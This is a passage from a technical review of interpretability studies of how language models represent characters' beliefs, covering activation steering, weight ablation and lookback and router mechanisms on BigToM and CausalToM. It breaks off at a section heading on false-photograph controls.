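If the model's leanings are normally distributed with equal spread in both conditions, as is usually assumed, a uniform shift in preference raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. Unedited Mistral scores 1.2. Steered Mistral scores 1.4, as does Mistral steered along a random direction. With 100 stories per condition, differences this small could be chance. Steering therefore seems to have mainly weakened a reality bias like that of three-year-olds. Still, the unedited model must have registered what characters saw, even where its answers did not reflect it.

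The way the probes define the joint direction also points to this explanation. The direction corresponds to texts in which Noor misses the swap and the statement names the old milk. A probe can identify these texts from separate signals for "missed the event" and "original state". Adding such a direction would push every answer towards the original state. The direction "false for the oracle" should push answers the same way, and it had a similar but smaller effect.

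By contrast, adding the protagonist's direction had no effect, even though its probe was the only one that gave some evidence of combining what Noor saw with the content of the statement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about the oracle's view overpowered it. Another possible reason is that "true for Noor" doesn't specify a milk, so adding that direction doesn't favor oat over almond.

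Zhu and colleagues also print every reply that steering changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and these show that many of the corrections depended on the answer format. Steering corrected 33 false-belief answers and made none wrong. But in 13 of the 33, Mistral without steering had already written the correct belief next to the wrong letter. In one story, a fisherman called Kofi doesn't notice an approaching storm. Mistral chose the letter for "there is a storm approaching" but wrote that Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing, "(but he is wrong)". In three more cases, it chose the wrong letter but wrote that the character was unaware of the change or didn't know the true state. So in 16 of the 33 corrected answers, the model had already worked out what the character knew, and steering only corrected the letter.

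Several of the steered model's replies also describe what the character believed at an earlier time. Cheng, a teacher, is unaware of a power cut, and the steered model says he believes the projector is ready to use "(before the power outage)". Such replies were errors in true-belief stories. Hiro watches the wind snap the branches off his bonsai, yet the steered model says he believes the tree is overgrown, "(initially)". Steering that pushes the model towards the story's original state would likely produce such answers.

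The grading program marked ten true-belief answers wrong only when the model was steered, including its answer to Noor's story. In that answer, the model gave the correct letter but followed it with a comment about the question instead of the required sentence. Two other replies failed in the same way, so part of the fall from 95% to 85% comes from formatting errors. Counting these three as correct would raise the steered model's sensitivity to about 1.6, which is still within the range that chance could explain.

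### Other tasks and other abilities

Zhu and colleagues then applied the directions from the forward belief task to the two other BigToM tasks. When the model had to predict what characters would do, false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40% and joint accuracy from 26% to 33%, while true-belief accuracy fell by two points. When it had to infer beliefs from actions, false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 38% and joint accuracy from 16% to 22%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, and average accuracy fell slightly. The directions therefore affect answers on tasks other than the one they came from, but so would directions that only made the model prefer the original state.

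The same edit raised Mistral's false-belief score on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%. Its score on all ToMi questions rose less, from 66.0% to 67.9%. Its scores barely changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (57.5% to 57.7%), and on three tests of grammar and sentence meaning. These controls make it unlikely that steering improved or damaged Mistral's general language ability. They don't test whether the model can still report what is really in the pitcher, which is the ability a push towards the original state would harm most.

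DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the other model in the study, gained 27 points on false-belief questions and lost 10 on true-belief ones, but its joint accuracy rose only from 37% to 38%. The steered model got exactly one of the two versions right in 61 of the 100 scenarios, up from 46 before steering. With two possible answers, getting exactly one right normally means the model named the same state whether or not the character had seen the change.

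### Larger gains in Llama-2

Bortoletto and colleagues compared both methods on the same task. They scored the models by which answer had the higher probability, so invalid replies cannot explain the results. The table shows true-belief, false-belief and joint accuracy as percentages, separated by slashes.

| Model | Unedited | Inference-time intervention | Contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|---|---|
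| Llama-2-7B | 44 / 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 / 44 | 66 / 71 / 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56 / 56 / 55 | 58 / 58 / 57 | 70 / 72 / 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 / 44 / 35 | 52 / 45 / 35 | 85 / 88 / 66 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 / 56 / 47 | 84 / 65 / 59 | 97 / 94 / 91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90 / 87 / 78 | 90 / 90 / 78 | 99 / 97 / 95 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69 / 75 / 56 | 69 / 76 / 59 | 92 / 97 / 89 |

Some of the baselines are weak. In the first row, unedited Llama-2-7B scores 44 on all three measures, and it does the same on the other two BigToM tasks. Because the three scores are equal, it must have got 44% of the scenarios right in both versions and the rest wrong in both, so it can't have been naming the same milk regardless of what Noor saw.

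The most likely cause is that the model always chose the same letter. Bortoletto and colleagues reused the data division of Zhu and colleagues, who print both versions of at least five scenarios. In each of these scenarios, the correct answer has the same letter in both versions, so a model that always chose "b" would get either both right or both wrong. Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored 56, 56 and 55, seems to have preferred the other letter.

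A model can thus reach a joint accuracy of about 56% on this test without reading the story, compared with 25% from random guessing. After contrastive activation addition, the two 7-billion-weight models still do no better than this 56%, although their separate scores suggest that they stopped relying on a single letter. Much of their improvement may come from starting to respond to the question at all.

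None of this explains the result for Llama-2-13B-chat, which answered both versions correctly in 91% of scenarios. A fixed preference for a letter or for the original state could not produce that result. The model's sensitivity also rose from 1.1 to 3.4. Because the added vector is the same in every story, the information that distinguishes Noor's two situations must have come from the text. This is the best evidence from steering that a model can hold information about what a character knows and fail to use it when answering.

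It is less clear whether the vector has anything to do with taking another person's perspective, as Bortoletto and colleagues suggest. It is the average difference between right and wrong answers, and right answers fit the story and answer the question as well as reflecting a character's point of view. A vector that made the model rely more on the text could improve its answers to any reading question, including ones about where the milk came from. Bortoletto and colleagues also did not test a random vector of the same size, since they tested each model only unedited and with the two steering methods.

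They did run BigToM's control with the musician, in which the milk stays the same, and every model improved with steering. They conclude that steering does not hurt performance on such stories. The result does rule out one possible side effect, that steered models attribute a false belief whenever something happens. But a general improvement in reading would also raise scores on stories in which nobody is mistaken.

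Results on the other BigToM tasks are a further reason for doubt. With the vector from the forward belief task, Llama-2-13B-chat's joint accuracy rose from 31% to 87% at inferring beliefs from actions, but only from 38% to 54% at predicting actions. Knowing Noor's perspective should help at least as much in predicting her actions as in inferring her beliefs from them. The two belief tasks word their answers the same way ("Noor believes..."), but the action task doesn't, so the vector may partly depend on the form of the answer. Both 70-billion-weight models also improved more on the backward belief task than on the action task.

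The steered model's scores on the backward task are also higher than one would expect from good reasoning alone. It agreed with the official answers in 97% of true-belief and 94% of false-belief stories, while people agreed with them in 82% and 72%. People and models may not have read exactly the same items, but such high agreement on uncertain inferences suggests that the vector uses some regularity in how BigToM's answers are written.

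Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, applied the method to Gemma-3-4B and 1,000 forward belief scenarios. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They also trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions" and compared the model's activations with and without steering. Steering raised the probe readings for perceiving and valuing emotions and lowered those for questioning and convergent thinking. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding mediates successful theory of mind.

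However, the emotion readings may change alongside the improvement without causing it. Showing that they mediate the gain would require steering the model while holding those readings constant and finding that the gain disappears. Stories about ruined mangoes and spoiled paintings also contain a lot of disappointment, so a vector made from them could affect the emotion probes even if emotion doesn't help the model answer.

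### Training the early layers

In *CoSToM*, "steering" refers to something closer to training. Li, Shi and Deng again use two copies of a model, one that reads a dialogue and one that answers questions from the first copy's activations. They add adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to the early layers of the first copy and train them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_{\text{dec}}\big(y \mid h^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}(x),\, q\big)$$

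where $x$ is the dialogue, $q$ a question about a speaker's beliefs, desires or intentions, and $y$ the correct answer. The second copy stays frozen. The error signal passes back through it to the adapters, which learn to produce activations from which the second copy can answer correctly.

In the camping negotiations, Llama-3's accuracy on the first speaker's desires at layer 24 rose from 2.39% to 51.48%. In the persuasion dialogues, accuracy on the persuader's desires at layer 2 rose from 51.03% to 99.23%. Li, Shi and Deng describe this as rescuing representations that would otherwise collapse in the deeper layers. But they trained the adapters on labelled answers to these same questions, and the scores at layer 24 had probably been poor because the second copy could not read that layer. The adapters may have learned only to put the answers in a form that the second copy can read, which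 could happen even if the original model had never represented the speakers' desires.

The researchers then had the second copy write the next line of each dialogue from the trained activations. Judges rated the theory of mind in these replies from 0 to 1:

| Method, with Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
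| Adapters in the early layers and throughout the second copy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CoSToM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

All three kinds of judge preferred CoSToM, so its benefit extends beyond the questions it trained on. It also beat the version with adapters throughout the second copy, although GPT-5.1 rated that version slightly higher for coherence and strategy. Li, Shi and Deng take this as evidence that social reasoning is localised in the model. A fairer test would train the same adapters to pass on something unrelated to mental states, such as the topics discussed so far. If the replies improved as much, the benefit would come from giving the second copy a better summary of the dialogue. The current experiment shows that better information about the speakers can improve a model's replies, but not that the original model's replies depended on such information in its early layers.

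### Altering a few sensitive weights

If adding something can improve answers, removing what the model needs should make them worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that theory-of-mind questions depend on most. They wrote stories like Kosinski's, had each model complete the last word, and estimated how sensitive its error was to each weight $\theta_i$:

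$$H_{ii} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the model's error on story $k$. They selected the most sensitive weights in each matrix, excluding any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text. They then replaced the selected weights with the average of the other weights in the same matrix.

The selected weights made up between 0.0002% and 0.005% of the total, depending on the model. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of 8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues tried 25 shares per model and reported the one that reduced theory-of-mind scores most, which tends to exaggerate the damage. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, so the selected weights do matter more than most.

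The test has two kinds of false-belief story, each with three true-belief controls. The table shows the accuracy of two base models on the stories in which an object may move.

| Story | Llama-3-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 48% | 20% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| The object never moves | 63% | 50.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 73% | 50.5% | 70% | 55% |
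| The character sees the move | 23.5% | 25% | 57.5% | 32.5% |

The second row is the most informative because its story doesn't require the model to separate belief from fact. James puts his keys in a drawer, his wife finds them and leaves them there, and the model has to say where he will look. Both models still became clearly worse at this. Across all 14 models that use rotary position encoding, accuracy fell by about 9 points on average in the false-belief stories and 13 in the controls. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on one kind of false-belief story even rose, from 87.5% to 96%, while all three of its controls got worse. From those false-belief stories alone, the damage would seem to have improved the model's theory of mind.

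Most models also did worse on MMLU and at repeating text word for word, especially long texts. Wu and colleagues call the effect on predicting ordinary text marginal, but Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 6.14 to 7.46. They attribute the broader decline to how these models keep track of word order.

An attention head decides how much to take from an earlier position by comparing a query vector $q_i$ at its own position with a key vector $k_j$ at the earlier one. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of numbers in both vectors by angles that grow with position. The match then depends on how far apart the two tokens are:

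$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i^{\top}\, M(j-i)\, k_j$$

where $M(j-i)$ is the combined rotation. Some pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next and others slowly. Wu and colleagues found that the sensitive weights cluster at the rotation speeds where queries and keys are largest.

Replacing these weights also disturbed attention sinks. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token when no other token is useful, and the altered keys made this pattern less stable. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, more than 30% of the sinks shifted, which sent attention to the wrong words. This could explain how damaging a few weights leads to poor answers, but it would affect almost any task that involves reading.

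The evidence that word position specifically matters is weaker. Wu and colleagues' repetition test counts how many of the original tokens appear anywhere in the copy, so a model could score perfectly with the words in the wrong order. For contrast, they applied the same treatment to Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary encoding, and its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%. But Jamba also replaces much of the transformer's attention with a different mechanism, which could explain the difference instead.

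*npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in August 2025. In a press release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, co-author Denghui Zhang said the results suggest that models use built-in patterns for tracking word positions to form "internal 'beliefs'". The experiments support the weaker claim that models with rotary encoding need intact attention to answer questions about stories, including questions about beliefs. Researchers could test whether some of the weights serve theory of mind in particular by selecting weights in the same way for stories without people and checking whether altering those weights harms answers to belief questions less. They could also remove individual attention heads that seem to handle beliefs, as others have done in Pythia.

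## By what steps does a model work out what a character believes?

Steering can change whether a model answers correctly about Noor's milk, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the words of the story to her belief. To find out, researchers propose an algorithm, use it to predict what the model will answer after they swap activations, and count how often the prediction is correct. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) concluded that Llama-3-70B-Instruct labels the characters, objects and drinks in a story by their order of appearance, then uses these labels to find the answer when it reaches the question. Working with smaller models, Steele and colleagues found that the activations holding an answer such as "blue" are separate from those that select between a character's belief and the facts. Both accounts have good evidence for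 very short stories but little evidence beyond them.

### Predicting the result of a swap

Interchange interventions can tell apart algorithms that produce the same answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the logic with a puzzle that David Premack introduced in 1983, five years after his study of Sarah the chimpanzee. The puzzle shows two pairs of items and asks whether both pairs have the same relation, meaning that both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the results:

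$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad \text{answer} = [B_1 = B_2]$$

A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a neural network answers "no" to AA–BC, where only the left pair matches, and "no" to DE–FF, where only the right pair does. If it uses this algorithm, some of its activations should encode $B_1$. Copying those activations from the run on DE–FF into the run on AA–BC should make the network represent both pairs as mismatched and answer "yes". If the copied activations stored only the final answer, the network would still answer "no", because both original runs gave that answer.

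An algorithm that correctly predicts all such swaps is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description with the same causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues argue that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Agreement is seldom perfect in practice, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\text{model}\big(o_n;\ h \leftarrow h(c_n)\big) = \text{algorithm}\big(o_n;\ v \leftarrow v(c_n)\big)\Big]$$

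Here $o_n$ is the original text, $c_n$ the text that supplies the replacement, $h$ the swapped activations, and $v$ the variable they supposedly encode.

Networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. When Geiger and others examined a network trained on the puzzle, they found no group of neurons that behaved like $B_1$ until they had rotated the space of activations. Researchers therefore often swap only part of a vector:

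$$h' = P\,h(c) + (I - P)\,h(o)$$

The matrix $P$ selects a subspace, defined by a small set of directions, and the swap changes only the part of the vector in that subspace. Prakash and colleagues swapped whole vectors and, in their main model, also subspaces. Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains $P$ so that the swaps produce the predicted answers.

### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

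In a typical CausalToM story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. Under the rules in the prompt, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. Some versions also specify who can see whom, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions."

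No character in these stories holds a false belief. Each container gets one drink, which never changes, so Bob either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. The model must track who knows what, as in FANToM, but never has to distinguish a false belief from the truth.

Prakash and colleagues built the stories from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks, and used 80 correctly answered items in each experiment. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without the sentences about who sees whom and 92% with them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% and 9%, so the study concentrates on large models.

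The proposed algorithm starts by giving every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob is character 1, the bottle is container 1 and beer is drink 1, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2. The IDs don't depend on the words themselves, so Carla might be character 1 in another story.

The model then uses the labels in what the researchers call a lookback. It places one copy of a label, the address, next to some information, the payload. It places a second copy, the pointer, at a later token where the information may be needed. If an attention head's query, made from the pointer, matches the key made from the address, the head attends to the address's position and copies the payload to the later token.

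The model needs two lookbacks to answer a question about what Bob believes is in the bottle. The table traces them through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The final token is the colon after the word "Answer".

| Layers | Position | Contents of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | "Character 1" and "container 1" |
| 33–38 | "beer" | The address "character 1, container 1" and the payload "drink 1" |
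| By 34 | Final token | The pointer "character 1, container 1", copied by way of "Bob" and "bottle" in the question |
| 34–52 | Final token | "Drink 1", retrieved by the binding lookback |
| After 56 | Final token | "Beer", retrieved by the answer lookback |

The binding lookback is so named because the address at "beer" binds the drink to a character and a container. This lookback retrieves only the label "drink 1". Between layers 52 and 56, the answer lookback uses that label as a pointer to fetch the word "beer".

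A language model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it can't yet determine which drink the answer will require. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why labelling the drinks is useful. The model can leave the information about each drink in place, with an address, and retrieve what it needs later.

### A swap that yields a third answer

The best evidence for the labels comes from swaps at the final token. Suppose the question is what Carla believes is in the cup, so the answer is coffee. In another story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, and the answer to the same question is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. The prediction depends on what those activations contain:

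| Contents of the copied activations | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |
| The drink itself | Tea |
| The label "drink 1" | Beer |

When the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, although neither run had given that answer. When they used layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between those ranges, the model replaces the label with the word, as the algorithm requires.

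Because the story has only two drinks, a swap that just made "coffee" less likely would also favour "beer". A further experiment makes this explanation unlikely. To see whether the mechanism extends to longer stories, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and found the same steps. Making the original answer less likely wouldn't explain why the model chose the predicted drink from the two that remained.

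### Testing the earlier steps

Another swap tested whether the address at each drink consists of ordering labels or names. Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the story's two sentences, so that Carla poured her coffee before Bob poured his beer. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story into the same words in the original. If the activations at "beer" recorded Bob's name, the model's answers should stay the same, since Bob pours the beer in both stories. If they recorded his place in the order, "beer" would now carry the address "character 2, container 2", which matches Carla and her cup in the original story, so the model should answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. It did so with activations from layers 33 to 38.

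The researchers also swapped the labels at their source, the names and containers in the story. Under the proposed algorithm, this alone should have no effect, because the address and the pointer are both copies of the same label. If Bob becomes character 2 in both places, they still match. The researchers then repeated the swap while holding the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change. This time the model switched to the other drink, with the strongest effect between layers 20 and 34. Few other explanations would predict both results.

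In these stories, the container alone identifies the drink, so a model could find the beer by looking for the bottle and ignoring Bob. To test whether the character matters, Prakash and colleagues used questions whose correct answer was "unknown" because the character had no belief about the container. When they changed the label of the character in the question to the other character's, the model named the drink. The character's label therefore affects whether the model answers with a drink or with "unknown".

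It is less clear how the model gets to "unknown". The published pseudocode compares the pointer with each address and returns a drink if an address matches, but it has no step for when none matches, which a full account of who knows what would need.

### When one character watches another

If Bob can observe Carla, he knows her cup holds coffee, although he didn't fill it. The binding lookback alone can't retrieve this, because the address at "coffee" is "character 2, container 2" and Bob is character 1. Prakash and colleagues propose a third step, the visibility lookback. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own label, a visibility ID, and later tokens use a copy of that label to retrieve information about Carla.

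The original story said that the character couldn't observe the other character, so the answer was "unknown". A second story said that the character could. The researchers copied activations at different positions from the second story into the model's run on the original, and checked whether the model now named the drink.

| Positions swapped | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who sees whom | 10–23 |
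| The question and the final tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap works without the other. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the address and the pointer when only one is changed. The same result could also arise if several layers copied the information gradually, because a swap at one position would then capture only part of it. This makes the visibility lookback less certain than the other two.

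Prakash and colleagues are also unsure what the model retrieves. When they stopped attention heads at the visibility sentence from reading the earlier sentences, the swaps became less effective. They suspect that the model retrieves the observed character's ordering label, which it could then use to find that character's drink, but they call this speculation.

### Other models and Noor's milk

The researchers repeated the whole-vector swaps on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, and found the same mechanism in both. None of the three models could reliably account for who saw whom when there were three characters, so the researchers left visibility out of the three-character experiments.

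BigToM provides a less artificial test. In one published example, the original story is the version in which Noor sees the milk swapped, so the answer is almond milk. A second story, on a different subject, has the answer "thrilling plot", the first of its two candidate answers. When Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activations from the second story into Noor's between layers 33 and 51, nearly the same range as in CausalToM, the model answered "oat milk". When they copied the activations after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot", as the algorithm predicts.

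These swaps are harder to interpret than those with Bob and Carla. In BigToM, the first state mentioned is always the one before the event, and a character who misses the event still believes that state holds. The copied activations could therefore represent "the first state", as the researchers propose, or "what was true before the change". Stories that mention the new state before the old one would distinguish the two.

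The results for visibility also resemble those from CausalToM. Swapping the sentence about what the character noticed reversed the answer up to layer 17, and swapping the question reversed it after layer 26. This is the study's most direct evidence about false beliefs, because the swap exchanges a character who has a false belief for one who doesn't. But the subspaces that encode the labels in BigToM differ considerably from those in CausalToM. The model seems to follow similar steps in both but store the labels in different forms. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary because the stories are too irregular for some of their experiments.

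### One slot for beliefs and facts

Steele and colleagues used texts in which belief and reality conflict from the start, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They varied the order of the two statements and gave base models a few solved examples, worded differently so that copying their pattern wouldn't help.

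Researchers trained a subspace to control what the model says Anna thinks. When they copied the activations in this subspace from a text with another colour, the model answered with that colour. They then repeated the copying while asking the model about the real colour. If the subspace specifically encoded Anna's belief, this should have had little effect on the answer.

A subspace trained on one kind of answer controlled the other kind almost as well. Steele and colleagues measure this as cross-frame transfer, where 1 means that the subspace controls both kinds equally well and 0 means that it controls the other kind no better than a random subspace does. Averaged over both directions of transfer, the score was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B. It was just as high when the texts were about materials instead of colours. They call the subspace a value slot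 and conclude that it holds the colour without marking it as believed or real. The slot may just be the model's usual way of representing which colour a word names.

The model also seems to use the same slot for beliefs it has to infer. In the stories about Carol, who sees only one of the two painters, the text never states what she believes. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on these stories and another on texts that state the belief outright. Each substantially controlled the other kind of answer, with scores from 0.74 to 0.97 in base models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace trained on inferred beliefs transferred well (0.89), but the one trained on stated beliefs did not (0.47). The two subspaces therefore overlap only partially, sharing about three of their eight dimensions.

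Carol's belief should depend on which painter she sees, so the researchers rewrote the stories to switch that painter. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of 200 cases, and Mistral-7B in 99.5%. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what changed none of Qwen's answers and 5% of Mistral's. These results rule out the explanation that the models ignore visibility and repeat whichever colour came last. But the experiment changed the text, not the activations, so it doesn't show where the models work out Carol's belief.

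### Readable at the colour, selected at the question

A probe at the colour word can tell whether the colour is believed or real, even if the slot doesn't mark the difference. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether a colour word came from the statement about Anna's belief or the one about reality. Its accuracy was 100% in every layer from 1 to 28, while probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance.

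The swaps show that the part of the activations that controls which colour the model says isn't the part that selects between belief and reality. The probe result alone is not enough to conclude that the model separates the two at the colour word. The probe's perfect accuracy in the first layer is unsurprising, since an attention head can detect "believes" or "in reality" a few words earlier.

The selection happens at the end of the question. To show this, Steele and colleagues took activations from an unrelated text about a belief involving a different object and colour, such as somebody believing that a ball is green. They copied a small subspace of these activations into the last token of "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour, red. The answer should become green if the subspace carried a colour, but blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it carried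 an instruction to report the belief.

The models switched to blue every time and never answered green. A subspace taken from a statement about reality had the opposite effect on questions about belief. The researchers call these subspaces routers. Using the wrong router produced at most 28% of the effect, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, so the belief and reality routers are largely separate. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect one verb.

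Steele and colleagues removed the routers from ordinary runs to check that the models normally use them. The table gives the share of questions the models answered correctly.

| Model and question | Intact | Router removed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, belief | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reality | 77% | 2% |

Removing the belief router tended to make the models report the real colour, while removing the reality router tended to make them report the believed colour. Removing a random subspace of eight dimensions made almost no difference. The models therefore need these directions to answer from the right perspective.

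As a check, the researchers copied a belief router into questions that already ask about belief. This should have changed nothing, but it made some of the Qwen models' answers wrong. The researchers think the copied activations differ slightly from those the model normally produces for such questions. Under a stricter standard that includes this check, the result for Qwen2.5-7B held in only three of five repetitions.

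The study also includes early results on second-order beliefs, such as what Ayla thinks Murat believes about the chocolate. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slot for first-order beliefs controlled second-order answers nearly as well (0.90). In Qwen2.5-14B, a separate router handled second-order questions and had no effect on first-order ones. Each finding comes from a single model, but if both hold more widely, a model may need a new mechanism at each level to select whose perspective to take, but not to represent the content of the belief.

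### How the two accounts fit together

Steele and colleagues propose that an inferred belief reaches the value slot through the lookback, while a stated belief gets there directly. They did not trace a lookback in their own models.

The router may be part of a lookback. In both studies, copying activations into the end of a question produced an answer that neither run had given: beer instead of coffee or tea, and blue instead of red or green. The copied activations seem to specify where to find the answer, not the answer itself. The router could therefore be a pointer that leads attention heads to the believed or the real colour. Steele and colleagues consider this possible but note that nobody has tested whether the router works through the queries and keys of attention.

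If it does, the model may after all use the information that the probe found. A pointer to "what Anna believes" needs a matching address, most obviously at the colour word, where the probe could tell the two statements apart. The experiments show that the value slot doesn't make the selection, but they leave open whether other directions at the same word help. Researchers could test this by swapping only the marks for belief and reality between the two colour words. If the model's answers also swapped, the marks would be part of the mechanism.

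In both accounts, the model works out the answer when it reaches the question. It stores labelled information as it reads the story, but neither study found a finished record of each character's beliefs before the question. This makes beliefs harder to find with probes. Between layers 34 and 52, the final token in Llama-3-70B-Instruct holds the label "drink 1", which has to be matched to the story to show that Bob believes the bottle contains beer. A probe for "beer" at that point might fail even though the model was about to give the right answer.

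### How far the results reach

None of these models is a reasoning model, and a reasoning model might replace some of these steps with written ones. They have between 7 and 405 billion weights, and all are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

The experiments used only correctly answered items, so the lookbacks explain only correct answers. A model that answers "chocolate" about a transparent bag of popcorn may have made a faulty visibility label, retrieved the wrong payload, or not used lookbacks at all. Running the same swaps on items the model gets wrong could help distinguish these possibilities.

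The stories also make labelling by order unusually easy. CausalToM has two characters who each act once, and Steele and colleagues use a handful of sentence patterns with a few colours. In a FANToM conversation, people come and go, and the relevant fact may be spread over several remarks, so the labels "first" and "second" might not be enough to track who heard what.

### Could a flexible method find any algorithm?

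A more basic objection is that the search may find an algorithm the model doesn't use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may transform the activations in any reversible way before swapping parts of them, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs still produce different activations at each layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each output. A sufficiently flexible transformation can in effect carry out the algorithm itself, much as a powerful decoder can infer a mental state that the model never computed.

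Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which Kristi gives something to somebody, with Juana as the only other person present. Using a flexible transformation, they obtained an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that solves this task, in language models with random weights. These models were untrained, so they had learned no algorithm that the method could find. On the puzzle with two pairs, an untrained network reached over 80%.

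The objection is much weaker when researchers allow only rotations and other simple linear transformations. Sutter and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't apply to these, and in their experiments the accuracy of linear transformations roughly tracked the model's performance on the task. Even the flexible transformation failed when the test sentences contained new names. Geiger and colleagues also hold that a claim about an algorithm makes sense only relative to a suitable set of allowed transformations, and they recommend judging such claims by how well they generalise and predict. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that required a non-linear transformation.

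Linear methods can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that happens to steer the output. The researchers trained swaps in Pythia-1B that made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to determine whether the verb was singular or plural, as if "the man" took "is" and "the woman" took "are", which is not how any competent model of English works. The transformations they used were only slightly more flexible than rotations, and they proved that rotations can fail in the same way under stricter conditions.

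A router could in principle be such an artefact. One direction might register that a text mentions a belief, and another might switch the output between two colours, with no connection between them in normal use. Removing the subspace helps check for this. When Sutter and colleagues removed a spurious feature for carrying the one in addition problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing OLMo-2's router reduced that model's accuracy on beliefs from 95.6% to zero, so the model needs something in that subspace, though not necessarily all eight dimensions. The removal test covers only the routers, so the evidence for the value slot still depends on swaps.

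The main results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct are less exposed to this problem because Prakash and colleagues obtained them by swapping whole vectors as well as selected subspaces. Swapping whole vectors involves no training, so nothing could be fitted to the desired answer. When the model outputs "beer" after such a swap, the copied activations must have caused it to choose the first drink, whatever else they contain.

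## Is this machinery specific to reasoning about minds?

The lookbacks and routers that Prakash et al. and Steele et al. describe let a model answer from a character's point of view, but they aren't obviously specific to reasoning about minds. A model could use the same steps to say what an old photograph shows or what colour a cup is in a painting. Two 2026 studies of models with 3 to 14 billion weights suggest that models do reuse machinery this way. A third, on larger models, found that social reasoning relies on mostly separate neurons. The results may be compatible, because the studies looked at different parts of the transformer and asked different kinds of question.

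### The false-photograph control

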